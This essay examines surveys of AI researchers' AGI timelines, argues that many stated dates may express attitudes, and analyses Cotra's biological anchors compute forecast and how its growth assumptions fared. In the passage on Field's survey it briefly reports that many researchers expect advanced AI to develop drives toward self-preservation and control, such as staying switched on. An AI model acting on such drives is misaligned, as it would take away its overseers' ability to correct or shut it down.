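Critics of AI Impacts' survey have used this result to suggest that researchers who give a 5% chance of extinction actually mean a much smaller one. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that people who mean 0.0001% and want a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers were genuine but the 5% answers were confused attempts at a tiny number. Grace adds that nobody else seems to have observed such an extreme effect, and that even if it proved common, the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable.

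These are good reasons to believe that people who write 5% mean roughly 5%, but they don't show that the same people would have kept that estimate after reading about lightning. Grace's last argument comes closer to showing this. People who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines have had more chances to compare the risk with other unlikely events, yet they give similar or somewhat higher estimates. This is some evidence, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to think about it a lot.

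The wording of a question can change an estimate by many orders of magnitude only when the probabilities are very small, as they can be in the early part of a timeline. The year given a 50% chance cannot shift on that scale. In 2016, the median chance of human-level AI within 20 years was 10% when AI Impacts asked about HLMI and 0.01% when it asked about all occupations. Readers who want to know whether AGI might come very soon are relying on these small probabilities.

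### What survives a change of wording

The date changes by 17 years depending on which points on the curve a survey asks for. It would change little if researchers had settled timelines, so no single answer can be a report of a stable belief about the date. Adamczewski remarks that a purist might describe expert opinion as "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. Many respondents probably had no date in mind until they read the question, and then worked one out from whatever it brought to mind.

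AI Impacts averages over the two formats, and Adamczewski over all four combinations of wording. The resulting date depends on which wordings the survey team happened to include, so averaging doesn't recover a true opinion behind the answers.

Still, the answers aren't noise, because wording can't explain some of the differences between them. In all three rounds, for example, people who studied in Asia gave earlier HLMI dates than others who answered the same questions. The dates for both HLMI and FAOL also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, though the questions stayed almost identical. Even the HLMI format that gave the later date in 2023, at 34 years, was below the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

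AI Impacts also estimated the date indirectly by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This gives only limited support to the HLMI estimate, because each person judged a single area, and one area should reach human level before all of them do. The calculation also assumes a steady pace, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

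## Why a request for an estimate can draw out an attitude

A researcher with no date in mind for AGI can still give one within seconds, possibly by answering an easier question. Estimating when machines will do every task better than people requires working out what AI systems still lack and how quickly the field will supply it. It is much easier to judge how impressive AI seems at the moment, whether AGI would be welcome, or whether respectable colleagues talk about it. The researcher then turns that reaction into a year, so someone enthusiastic about AI might say 2035, while someone irritated by the hype might say 2100.

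On this view, AI Impacts asks researchers for estimates, but the years they give often express attitudes instead. The idea has precedents in research on political opinion and on how people value public goods.

### Answers from people without an opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 paper *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* analysed interviews in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

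Answers from the first interview predicted those from the third as well as answers from the second did. If these voters had been gradually changing their minds, perhaps for good reasons, their more recent answers should have been the better guide. The only plausible explanation Converse could find was that some people never changed their position and the rest answered at random. One question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power, fitted this model almost perfectly. The others fitted a little less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds.

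If a fraction p of people have fixed opinions and the rest toss a coin, the fraction who take the same side twice is p + (1 − p)/2. This equals 13/20 when p is 0.3, so under this model only about three voters in ten would have had a real opinion on the typical question. On housing and power, Converse put the share below 20%.

Badly written questions could also produce unstable answers. To check this, Converse looked at people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were considerably more stable, so the question worked for people who already cared about the issue.

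AI researchers know much more about AI than the average voter knows about housing policy, but they may not have thought much about dates. Only 7.6% of ESPAI respondents had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. The low figure helps Grace and colleagues defend the survey against the charge that enthusiasts dominated it, but it also suggests that most respondents had no carefully worked-out date. They may still have given the question some thought, since the 7.6% excludes anyone who had thought "a lot" about it.

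The survey contains another hint that researchers seldom compare dates. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much their expectations for HLMI's arrival differed from a typical colleague's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot". The dates people gave in the same survey varied so widely that many of these 671 must have been wrong about their colleagues.

### Feelings expressed as numbers

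An answer chosen at random doesn't express an attitude, so a closer precedent is *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999), a paper on people who answer questions in dollars. Some said how much they would pay to solve an environmental problem, and others set the damages that a company should pay as punishment for injuring someone. The paper argues that these amounts mostly express how strongly people like or dislike something.

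In one experiment, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum considered public problems such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Each visitor answered in only one way, either by naming a sum they would pay or by rating the problem's importance, their political support for a solution, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The 37 problems ranked in much the same order on all four scales. The dollar ranking correlated with the other three at 0.76 to 0.84, and its own reliability was only 0.87. In a second experiment, 899 adults considered 28 cases of injury, and the damages they set closely followed other people's ratings of how outrageously the company had behaved.

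Kahneman and colleagues write each answer as

X = A + S + e

where A is the feeling that all the scales share, S is whatever is specific to the question, and e is random error. S is not zero. People demanded more money from large companies than from small ones, although a company's size had no effect on how outrageous they found its behaviour. But A accounts for much more of the variation than S does.

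If the amounts people offer express feelings, they should vary only weakly with quantities, and this is what researchers found. They told separate groups that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds drowned in oil ponds each year, and asked what people would pay for nets to cover the ponds. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. According to Kahneman and colleagues, people probably picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and their answer reflects how they feel about that picture, which is the same however many birds there are.

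Unlike a judgment of what a bird is worth, a timeline can turn out to be right or wrong, but people take similar shortcuts with factual questions. When they read about someone "argumentative, flashy, self-confident and competitive", they think the person is more likely to be a lawyer than an engineer because the description fits their idea of a lawyer. They pay too little attention to how many lawyers and engineers there are. A researcher might similarly judge how close AGI is by how much the latest chatbot seems like a person.

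In a survey of timelines, A would be the researcher's feeling about AGI, and S would include everything the researcher knows about the speed of AI progress. On the attitude reading, A outweighs S. This can happen even if researchers are careful and sincere, though some may not be. Survey specialists call settling on the first acceptable answer to save effort "satisficing", and a questionnaire full of requests for numbers makes it tempting. They call choosing an answer to show which side one is on, even if one privately believes something else, "expressive responding". Pat Hayes may have been doing this when he told Kruel that the risk of extinction was zero and the whole idea ludicrous.

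### Two difficulties with the theory

People who long for AGI may give an early year, but so may people who are terrified of it. Many researchers have both reactions. In the 2023 ESPAI round, Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad results from HLMI. If hope and fear can each explain an early date, the theory that estimates express attitudes can account for almost any answer. To test it, researchers would have to measure the feelings separately and say in advance which dates should go with them.

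A rival explanation for unstable dates is that a researcher may have a sound view of what AI systems lack but no skill at converting it into a year. "Forty years" might mean that important pieces are missing and nobody knows how to find them, while "five years" might mean that only engineering remains. A change in the question's wording could easily alter these numbers, but they would still contain information about the technology. A survey team could get this information more directly by asking what is missing.

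### Consistency between answers

Someone with a worked-out timeline should give answers that fit together. The large gap between the dates for all tasks and all jobs is one sign that many researchers don't have such a timeline. Another is that the combined forecasts in the 2023 survey put AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, later than HLMI, even though HLMI requires machines to do every task, including that one. Confusion between tasks and jobs can't explain this second inconsistency, because both questions were about tasks.

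The changes since 2016 are also hard to reconcile. Between 2016 and 2023, the predicted date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but Grace and colleagues report that predictions moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey. These results don't strictly contradict each other, since HLMI depends on the hardest task, which may not be among the 18. Still, if most of these tasks are expected to take longer, it is odd to expect machines to master all tasks sooner.

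Inconsistent answers are evidence that people didn't work out an estimate, but they don't show that people reported a feeling instead. An experiment modelled on the drowning birds study would be more informative. AI Impacts could ask three separate groups for the chance of HLMI within ten, twenty and forty years, respectively. If people are reporting how plausible HLMI feels, the three groups should give similar percentages.

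ESPAI respondents who received fixed years saw all three periods together, and they gave higher probabilities for the longer ones. Their answers could still express an attitude rather than an estimate, because Kahneman and colleagues found that people take account of a quantity when they see it vary. When the same person judges several species with different losses, even the value they put on saving a species depends on how far its population has fallen.

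### Reactions to news

The best evidence against reading the dates as attitudes is that the HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If the dates reflected lasting loyalties or a settled dislike of hype, they should not have changed so much in about fourteen months. The new dates also can't come from a habit of naming the same comfortable number of years, since the expected wait fell from about 38 years to 24.

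But feelings can also change quickly. ChatGPT had appeared between the two rounds, and many people found it astonishing. Looking at which predictions moved helps distinguish excitement from learning. General excitement should have made everything seem closer, whereas a researcher who was learning from ChatGPT should have revised predictions about AI writing more than predictions about AI driving.

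The predictions for particular tasks mostly show the second pattern. Grace and colleagues report that, among respondents who named years, the predicted date for a bestselling novel or story moved earlier by about six years, and the date for good answers to questions with no definite answer by about five. The dates for truck driving, folding laundry and assembling LEGO moved by less than a year. The date for a robot that could outrun the fastest people in a five-kilometre race fits the pattern badly, because it also moved earlier by more than three years. But with nearly forty comparisons, about two would look statistically significant by chance.

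The changes in forecasts for general milestones are harder to explain in this way. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the average prediction moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Part of the contrast with HLMI is arithmetic, because a nearby date has less room to move. If someone in 2022 expected a task in 2032 and someone in 2023 expected it in 2031, the wait fell from ten years to eight, or by 20%. The wait for HLMI fell by 37%. The contrast is therefore much smaller in proportional terms than when HLMI's thirteen-year shift is compared with the tasks' one-year shift, but the forecast for HLMI, the vaguer milestone, still moved more. Researchers seem to have learned from the new systems, and some may also have been influenced by the mood.

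By contrast, an experiment on how experts react to arguments found that their views on AI hardly changed, whichever of four passages they read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, who rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of the passages. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI safety, included for comparison.

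Field takes this as support for the idea that people hold stable worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. A short excerpt also contains little that would be new to someone who works in AI. People who don't change their minds after five minutes of reading may have good reasons for their views.

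### Hopes and professional pride

If the dates people give express attitudes, they should correlate with those people's hopes, fears or loyalties. Field found a similar correlation between people's wishes about AGI and their technical beliefs. People who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that misbehave. Among those who wanted nobody ever to build AGI, the average was 1.8.

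This could be wishful thinking, or people who think that AI is easy to switch off may want it sooner because they see less reason to delay it. The "timelines" in this survey are about when respondents would like AGI to arrive, so the result doesn't concern when they expect it.

Anyone could check the published ESPAI data for a connection between hopes and dates, since many respondents both rated how good or bad HLMI would be and estimated when it would arrive. But a correlation would again have two explanations, since people may fear AGI because they expect it soon. An experiment could separate them by giving some respondents a passage about AGI's benefits, with no information about its timing. If their dates then differed from everyone else's, feelings would be the likely cause.

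Neither hope nor fear alone explains the regional results. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others did. They also gave a higher median probability of an extremely good outcome than those from North America (15% compared with 10%), and a higher median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment (10% compared with 5%).

Respondents showed a clearer hint of professional pride when AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The largest group of answers, 91, named computer and mathematical jobs, while 77 named scientific jobs, 56 healthcare and 49 management. AI researchers often chose work much like their own. They may overrate it, or they may know its difficulties better than they know those of a nurse's work. AI Impacts could learn more by asking nurses, lawyers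 and builders the same question. If each profession put itself last, pride or familiarity would be a better explanation than the real difficulty of the work.

### Payment and reasons

AI Impacts offered each 2023 respondent $50, regardless of their answers. A survey team could instead offer some respondents a bonus for accuracy and check whether their predictions differed from everyone else's. A bonus due in 2047 would motivate few people, so the team could base it on predictions about tasks that might become feasible within two or three years.

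Paying respondents would be a good way to test for satisficing and expressive responding, because people who could give a better answer would have a reason to do so. But it wouldn't reliably detect the mechanism that Kahneman and colleagues describe. Someone who has only a feeling to go on can't produce a better estimate for money, so the paid and unpaid groups might agree even if both were translating feelings into years.

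Asking people for their reasons is more informative than asking only for a date. Field did not ask what people based their dates on, but did ask how well they knew the ideas behind arguments about AI risk. 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term less well were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was weak, at 0.23. In Field's view, scepticism may therefore come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

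Researchers can know an argument without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Machine-learning terms were also often unfamiliar, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard kind of statistical model. Since the arguments concern danger, the survey provides little evidence of how well researchers know the arguments about dates.

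Some respondents had clear reasons for rejecting what they read. One objected to naive extrapolation from a graph, pointing out that if Moore's law continued for long enough, transistors would have to become smaller than physics allows. Another complained only of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Other people can test the first objection by checking whether the trend is likely to hit a limit before it reaches AGI.

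Some surveys of AI timelines collect written reasons, but people can invent reasons after choosing a number. A better test would be to ask respondents in advance which development would change their date, and by how much. Somebody with a real estimate should be able to answer, and should revise the date if that development occurs.

### Asking about attitudes openly

Other survey teams have avoided the problem by not asking for dates. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had published papers on AI and related subjects in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Most questions asked how far people agreed with a statement. When asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were more likely to want AI to develop as quickly as possible.

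O'Donovan and colleagues chose this approach because they think surveys of predictions "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research". They criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also object that the survey team decides which events matter. A researcher who worries most about the power of a few large companies can't express that by giving a probability of human extinction.

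They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" so that people could raise their own concerns, and sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories. The largest were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Only 3% were about existential risk, the possibility of advanced AI causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

The criticism applies to a headline that reports one median year, but not to the widely scattered answers behind it. An agree-disagree scale can hide more of the disagreement, since the 51% who called AGI inevitable may include someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300. They may also have had different things in mind, because O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined.

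The 3% figure doesn't conflict with ESPAI's median extinction risk of 5% either. A person can believe that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and still worry more about false information, which is already causing harm. The two surveys mostly agree when they ask similar questions. When AI Impacts asked about concern rather than probability, false information also came top, out of eleven scenarios. Grace and colleagues report that 86% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

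O'Donovan and colleagues describe a smaller survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. They report that 76% of its 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is better understood as an opinion about a technical premise than as a forecast, because someone could reject current approaches and still expect AGI very soon from a better one. Answers also depend on how much a method can change and still be "current". Some respondents may have used the question to show what they thought of the hype.

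The same survey also included a question that was openly about attitudes rather than predictions. 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

Field combined the two kinds of question in the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% of respondents agreed. A person who expects AGI in 2060 might agree because that is a long time away, or disagree because preparations could take decades. Two separate questions would have shown when each person expects AGI and how much time they think would be enough, but neither can be worked out from the answer to the combined question.

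### The uses of an attitude survey

Researchers' preferences matter even if their predicted dates are useless. A government considering new rules for AI will want to know whether the people who build it would support them. O'Donovan and colleagues found that two-thirds of the researchers they surveyed thought the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects on the world. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Respondents don't need any skill at forecasting to answer such questions.

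An attitude survey can also correct mistaken ideas about what researchers want. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Some 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed. These figures count against claims that the field as a whole wants to race ahead or to slow down. Researchers' preferences might also indirectly affect when AGI arrives, since researchers have some choice over which projects to join, but the survey can't show by how much.

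Comparisons with the public are useful for the same reason. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a survey of the UK public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. A politician could learn from this that ignorance alone doesn't explain the public's concern about these harms.

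When a survey asks for attitudes directly, respondents don't have to turn their feelings into years, but their answers can still depend on context. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 museum visitors how much satisfaction they would get from helping with each of two problems. For the problem they saw first, people gave higher ratings to saving coral reefs (3.5) than to fighting a cancer that affects the elderly (2.8). For the problem they saw second, the order reversed, with the reefs at 3.2 and the cancer at 4.2. Researchers who call a danger from AI extremely concerning in a survey about AI might rate it lower if they had just been asked about war or disease.

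## What a concrete argument needs, with computing power as the example

Someone who suspects that researchers' dates express their feelings about AI can ask instead for an argument that derives a date from premises other people can check. Karnofsky (2021) recalls in *AI Timelines* that producing one was hard. When Karnofsky and some colleagues first took their ideas about transformative AI to AI researchers and economists, they couldn't state the case clearly enough to give anyone "a fair chance to shoot it down". They then spent years on technical reports and paid outside experts to review them. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which derives a date from the growth of computing power.

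### The parts of an argument

An argument for a date needs seven things:

1. A milestone that people would recognise if it happened.
2. A quantity that drives progress and that somebody can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model.
3. A threshold, meaning the amount of that quantity the milestone requires, with a reason for choosing that amount.
4. A growth rate, which turns the distance to the threshold into years.
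5. A reason to think that reaching the threshold is enough. A town with plenty of steel still can't build a bridge if it has no engineers.
6. A range of uncertainty for every number.
7. An observation, well before the predicted date, that would count against the argument. Sarma and colleagues suggest one for people with long timelines, who should revise their assumptions if AI systems start to complete software projects of several weeks on their own.

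"Progress is fast" and "something fundamental is lacking" are both compatible with AGI in 2035 and with AGI in 2135. The first gives only a vague rate of progress, and we can't estimate a date from a rate without also knowing how much progress is still needed. The second implies that AI is short of some threshold, but leaves out what is missing, how anyone would recognise it, and how often researchers find things like it.

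The claim that AI still lacks fundamental ideas can be made concrete, though. In 2011 Burfoot tried to do this by guessing how many fundamental innovations were missing and how often they came. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, did something similar with a common complaint at the time, that AI systems couldn't learn an unfamiliar video game in a few hours as people do. Cotra estimated that training a model to do this would take about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and cost $200 million, more than the result was worth to anyone. If so, the lack of such a model in 2020 was poor evidence that an idea was missing. The estimate could also be tested. If a company had spent far more than $200 million on the problem and failed, sceptics would have had evidence against it.

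### From a gap to a date

Developers can improve a model by using more operations to train it, or by finding algorithms that get more out of each operation. Effective compute combines the two. If a new algorithm needs a third as many operations as an old one to reach the same result, 10²⁵ operations with the new one count as 3 × 10²⁵ with the old one. The two growth factors multiply, so effective compute grows sixfold in a year if developers use three times as many operations and their algorithms become twice as efficient.

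If the growth rate is constant, the time until the threshold is

years = log(required effective compute / current effective compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

If AGI requires a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run, and that compute grows tenfold a year, the wait is log(1,000,000) / log(10), or 6 years. At threefold growth, it is about 12.6 years. If AGI instead requires a hundred million times today's compute, the waits become 8 years and about 16.8 years.

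At these growth rates, a hundredfold mistake about how much computing power AGI requires therefore changes the estimated date by only two to four years, though people's guesses differ by much more than a factor of a hundred. The wait is twice as long at the slower rate as at the faster one.

### Cotra's anchors

Cotra wanted to know how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained one, so Cotra used comparisons with biology to form six rival hypotheses, called anchors.

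Three of them assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than a human brain. The number of operations needed to train it is

F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its experience. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and allowed the model ten times as many, because human designs may be less efficient than evolution's. P is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable values, and Cotra's central estimate was 3 × 10¹⁴. K × P^α is the number of training examples a network of this size needs. H is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model is doing well on one example.

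With Cotra's values of about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁸ operations for a horizon of one year and less than 10³¹ for a horizon of one second. Cotra called the horizon, H, the biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but evolution may have needed whole generations to select animals that learn well, and training a model to learn as efficiently as a person might take similarly long trials. In a simple calculation of how short and long trials might average out, Cotra found that changing one parameter from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes. The three neural network anchors therefore cover short, medium and long horizons.

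The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI systems need far more experience than children do. The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but trains over long horizons.

The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ operations per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. That makes 10⁴¹ operations over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds of their evolution.

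| Anchor | Median operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Each median is the middle of a wide distribution. Cotra lowered the probabilities at the low end of these distributions, reasoning that if an affordable training run could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. She gave a probability of about zero to amounts below 10²³ operations, the amount DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft player AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of amounts from there up to 10²⁷. This adjustment raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. Cotra then combined the distributions according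 to their weights. For the last case in the table, she assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century.

To turn the number of operations needed into a date, Cotra forecast how much developers would spend on a training run, how quickly computing would become cheaper, and how quickly algorithms would improve. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 1.3, which leaves about 2.8 for larger budgets and cheaper hardware. According to the summary in Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the resulting probability that transformative AI has arrived reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, and is still just under 80% in 2100.

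### Where opinion enters

Biology doesn't determine the weights of 30% for the medium horizon and 10% for the genome. Cotra was open about this, and used the phrase "somewhat arbitrarily" for both the division into three horizons and the thousandfold adjustment to the lifetime anchor.

Different weights could change the result greatly. Cotra put the chance that the long-horizon anchor or one needing less computation would be enough at about 80%, but could see how someone else might say a third. That person wouldn't reach a 50% chance until at least the evolution anchor, which requires about three million times more operations than Cotra's medium-horizon median. Someone who thinks even evolution's computation would probably not be enough gets a median date after 2100. Cotra didn't see how anyone could defend that last view, but that judgment is also an opinion.

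The choice of anchors matters as well as their weights. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reproduces the summary of a 2020 review by the economist David Roodman, who mainly criticized the draft report for being too "ecumenical". In a weighted mixture, even an implausible anchor widens the final range. The alternative is to treat the anchors as imprecise measurements of one quantity and average them, as one would with six thermometers in one room, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This produces a much narrower range. A mixture is the better choice here because the lifetime and evolution anchors are competing theories about what training has to achieve, and averaging contradictory theories can produce a number that neither supports. The mixture still depends on somebody's opinion of how likely each theory is.

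Cotra's model divides one large judgement into several smaller ones, and readers can compare each with other people's estimates. For instance, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the model's assumptions about hardware prices, spending and algorithms with forecasts on related questions from participants in a 2022 tournament.

### Whether brains tell us anything about the date

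Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejects the whole approach. The essay is a series of imaginary dialogues, the first with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky thinks such estimates reveal very little about when AGI will arrive, because the brain's computation reflects just one design that evolution happened to find, while an AI's requirements depend on what its builders know. They might need far less computing power than any anchor suggests if they have the right idea, or fail even with far more if they don't.

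Yudkowsky also thought that Cotra's dates were too late. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, researchers would probably find better ones before then. Someone could accept his separate claim that brains are a poor guide without expecting AGI early.

Cotra's own numbers support the first objection. The medians of the six anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, so biology hardly narrows down the requirement. At 3.6-fold growth a year, crossing that range takes about 23 years, while at tenfold growth it takes 13. Faster growth therefore makes the choice of anchor matter less for the date, provided the true requirement lies within the range.

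In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms of the report but defends it as a way to set limits on the timeline. On this reading, the model estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI even if nobody found a fundamentally better method. A breakthrough would only bring that date forward, so Yudkowsky's objection would not undermine its use as the later limit.

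This is a good answer to the charge that the model ignores new ideas, but it makes the fifth requirement, a reason why the threshold is enough, much more important. A date can be a late limit only if that much computing power would produce transformative AI. Cotra gave a 90% chance that some anchor would prove sufficient, provided researchers also had the necessary data and training environments, which money and chips don't guarantee. Karnofsky didn't treat the model's date as a late limit in his own forecast, which gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, a few years later than the model's date for the same odds.

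Cotra's view soon moved closer to Yudkowsky's on the date, though not on the method. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* lists Cotra's personal estimates from 2022 as 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. In two years, the median had moved twelve years earlier. The new timeline also rises steeply and then flattens. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030, these figures imply a 41% chance that it arrives in the next decade, but if it hasn't arrived by 2040, the chance for the decade after that is only 20%. This would make sense if spending can't keep growing so fast for long, or if a failure to arrive by 2040 would suggest that computing power wasn't the main obstacle.

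### The growth rate that was wrong

Most of the debate about Cotra's report concerned its anchors, but its largest known error was in the growth rate of effective compute. Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI in 2025. Effective compute had been growing about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had assumed 3.6-fold. Cotra's forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close, but they didn't account for developers also training their models for longer. Algorithms had improved threefold a year, compared with the 1.3-fold Cotra assumed.

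Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the best image-recognition system of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimise directly for a system that doesn't exist yet. Alexander thinks the figure was wrong because algorithms improve slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and much faster on the hard tasks at the frontier.

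Critics noticed this weak point early on. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* observes that Cotra put most of the effort into the anchors and relatively little into forecasting prices, algorithms and spending. The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar complaint about the forecast for algorithms. Cotra had already acknowledged in the report that algorithmic progress got the least attention of any component.

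The simple formula shows how much this mattered. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Starting from there, effective compute reaches the anchors' medians in these years:

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
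| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

These dates are only rough, because growth won't stay constant for decades. Cotra's full model has a later median than the medium-horizon anchor has here, although that anchor is near the middle of the distribution. Still, the faster rate brings even the evolution anchor into the 2030s. Effective compute would have passed the lifetime anchor's median around 2025, and AI had not by then changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. This is early evidence against the lifetime anchor, but only mild, because its distribution extends well above the median.

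Alexander reports a similar result from a fuller calculation. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to allow for AI that speeds up AI research, and got a median estimate of 2043. When Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's, the model gave 2030.

So Yudkowsky was probably right that Cotra's dates were too late, but not because of a new paradigm. Alexander judges that progress since 2020 has mostly come from more computing power and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra expected. The biggest exception is the models introduced in 2024 that use more computation to reason before they answer, but Alexander considers this too small a change to prove Yudkowsky right about a new paradigm.

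### The inputs in 2026

The rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. To estimate how much ability extra computation adds, they compared models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family shared algorithms and data but differed in the amount of computation. Ho and colleagues attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. Their central estimate was that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

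The estimates from the three families differed widely, however, at four-, five- and twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. If the number of operations grows 3.6-fold a year, a millionfold gap in effective compute takes 10.8 years to close with no algorithmic progress, 4.5 years with sixfold progress a year and 2.7 years with fiftyfold progress a year. A forecast that uses the middle figure should also take the other two into account.

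Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in ability. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest runs would have reached about 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

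Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computation these models used. The company that pays for the training can easily measure the compute, but other people may have to guess. If a new model used less computation than people think, anyone who calculates algorithmic progress from public figures will underestimate it, because the model's algorithms must be better than they think.

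It is also unclear what "algorithmic" covers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer, because better training data can produce the same savings. Known inventions account for less of the savings than one might expect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network at a time, with a two- or threefold gain, and five other well-known changes with a combined gain of less than 1.5-fold.

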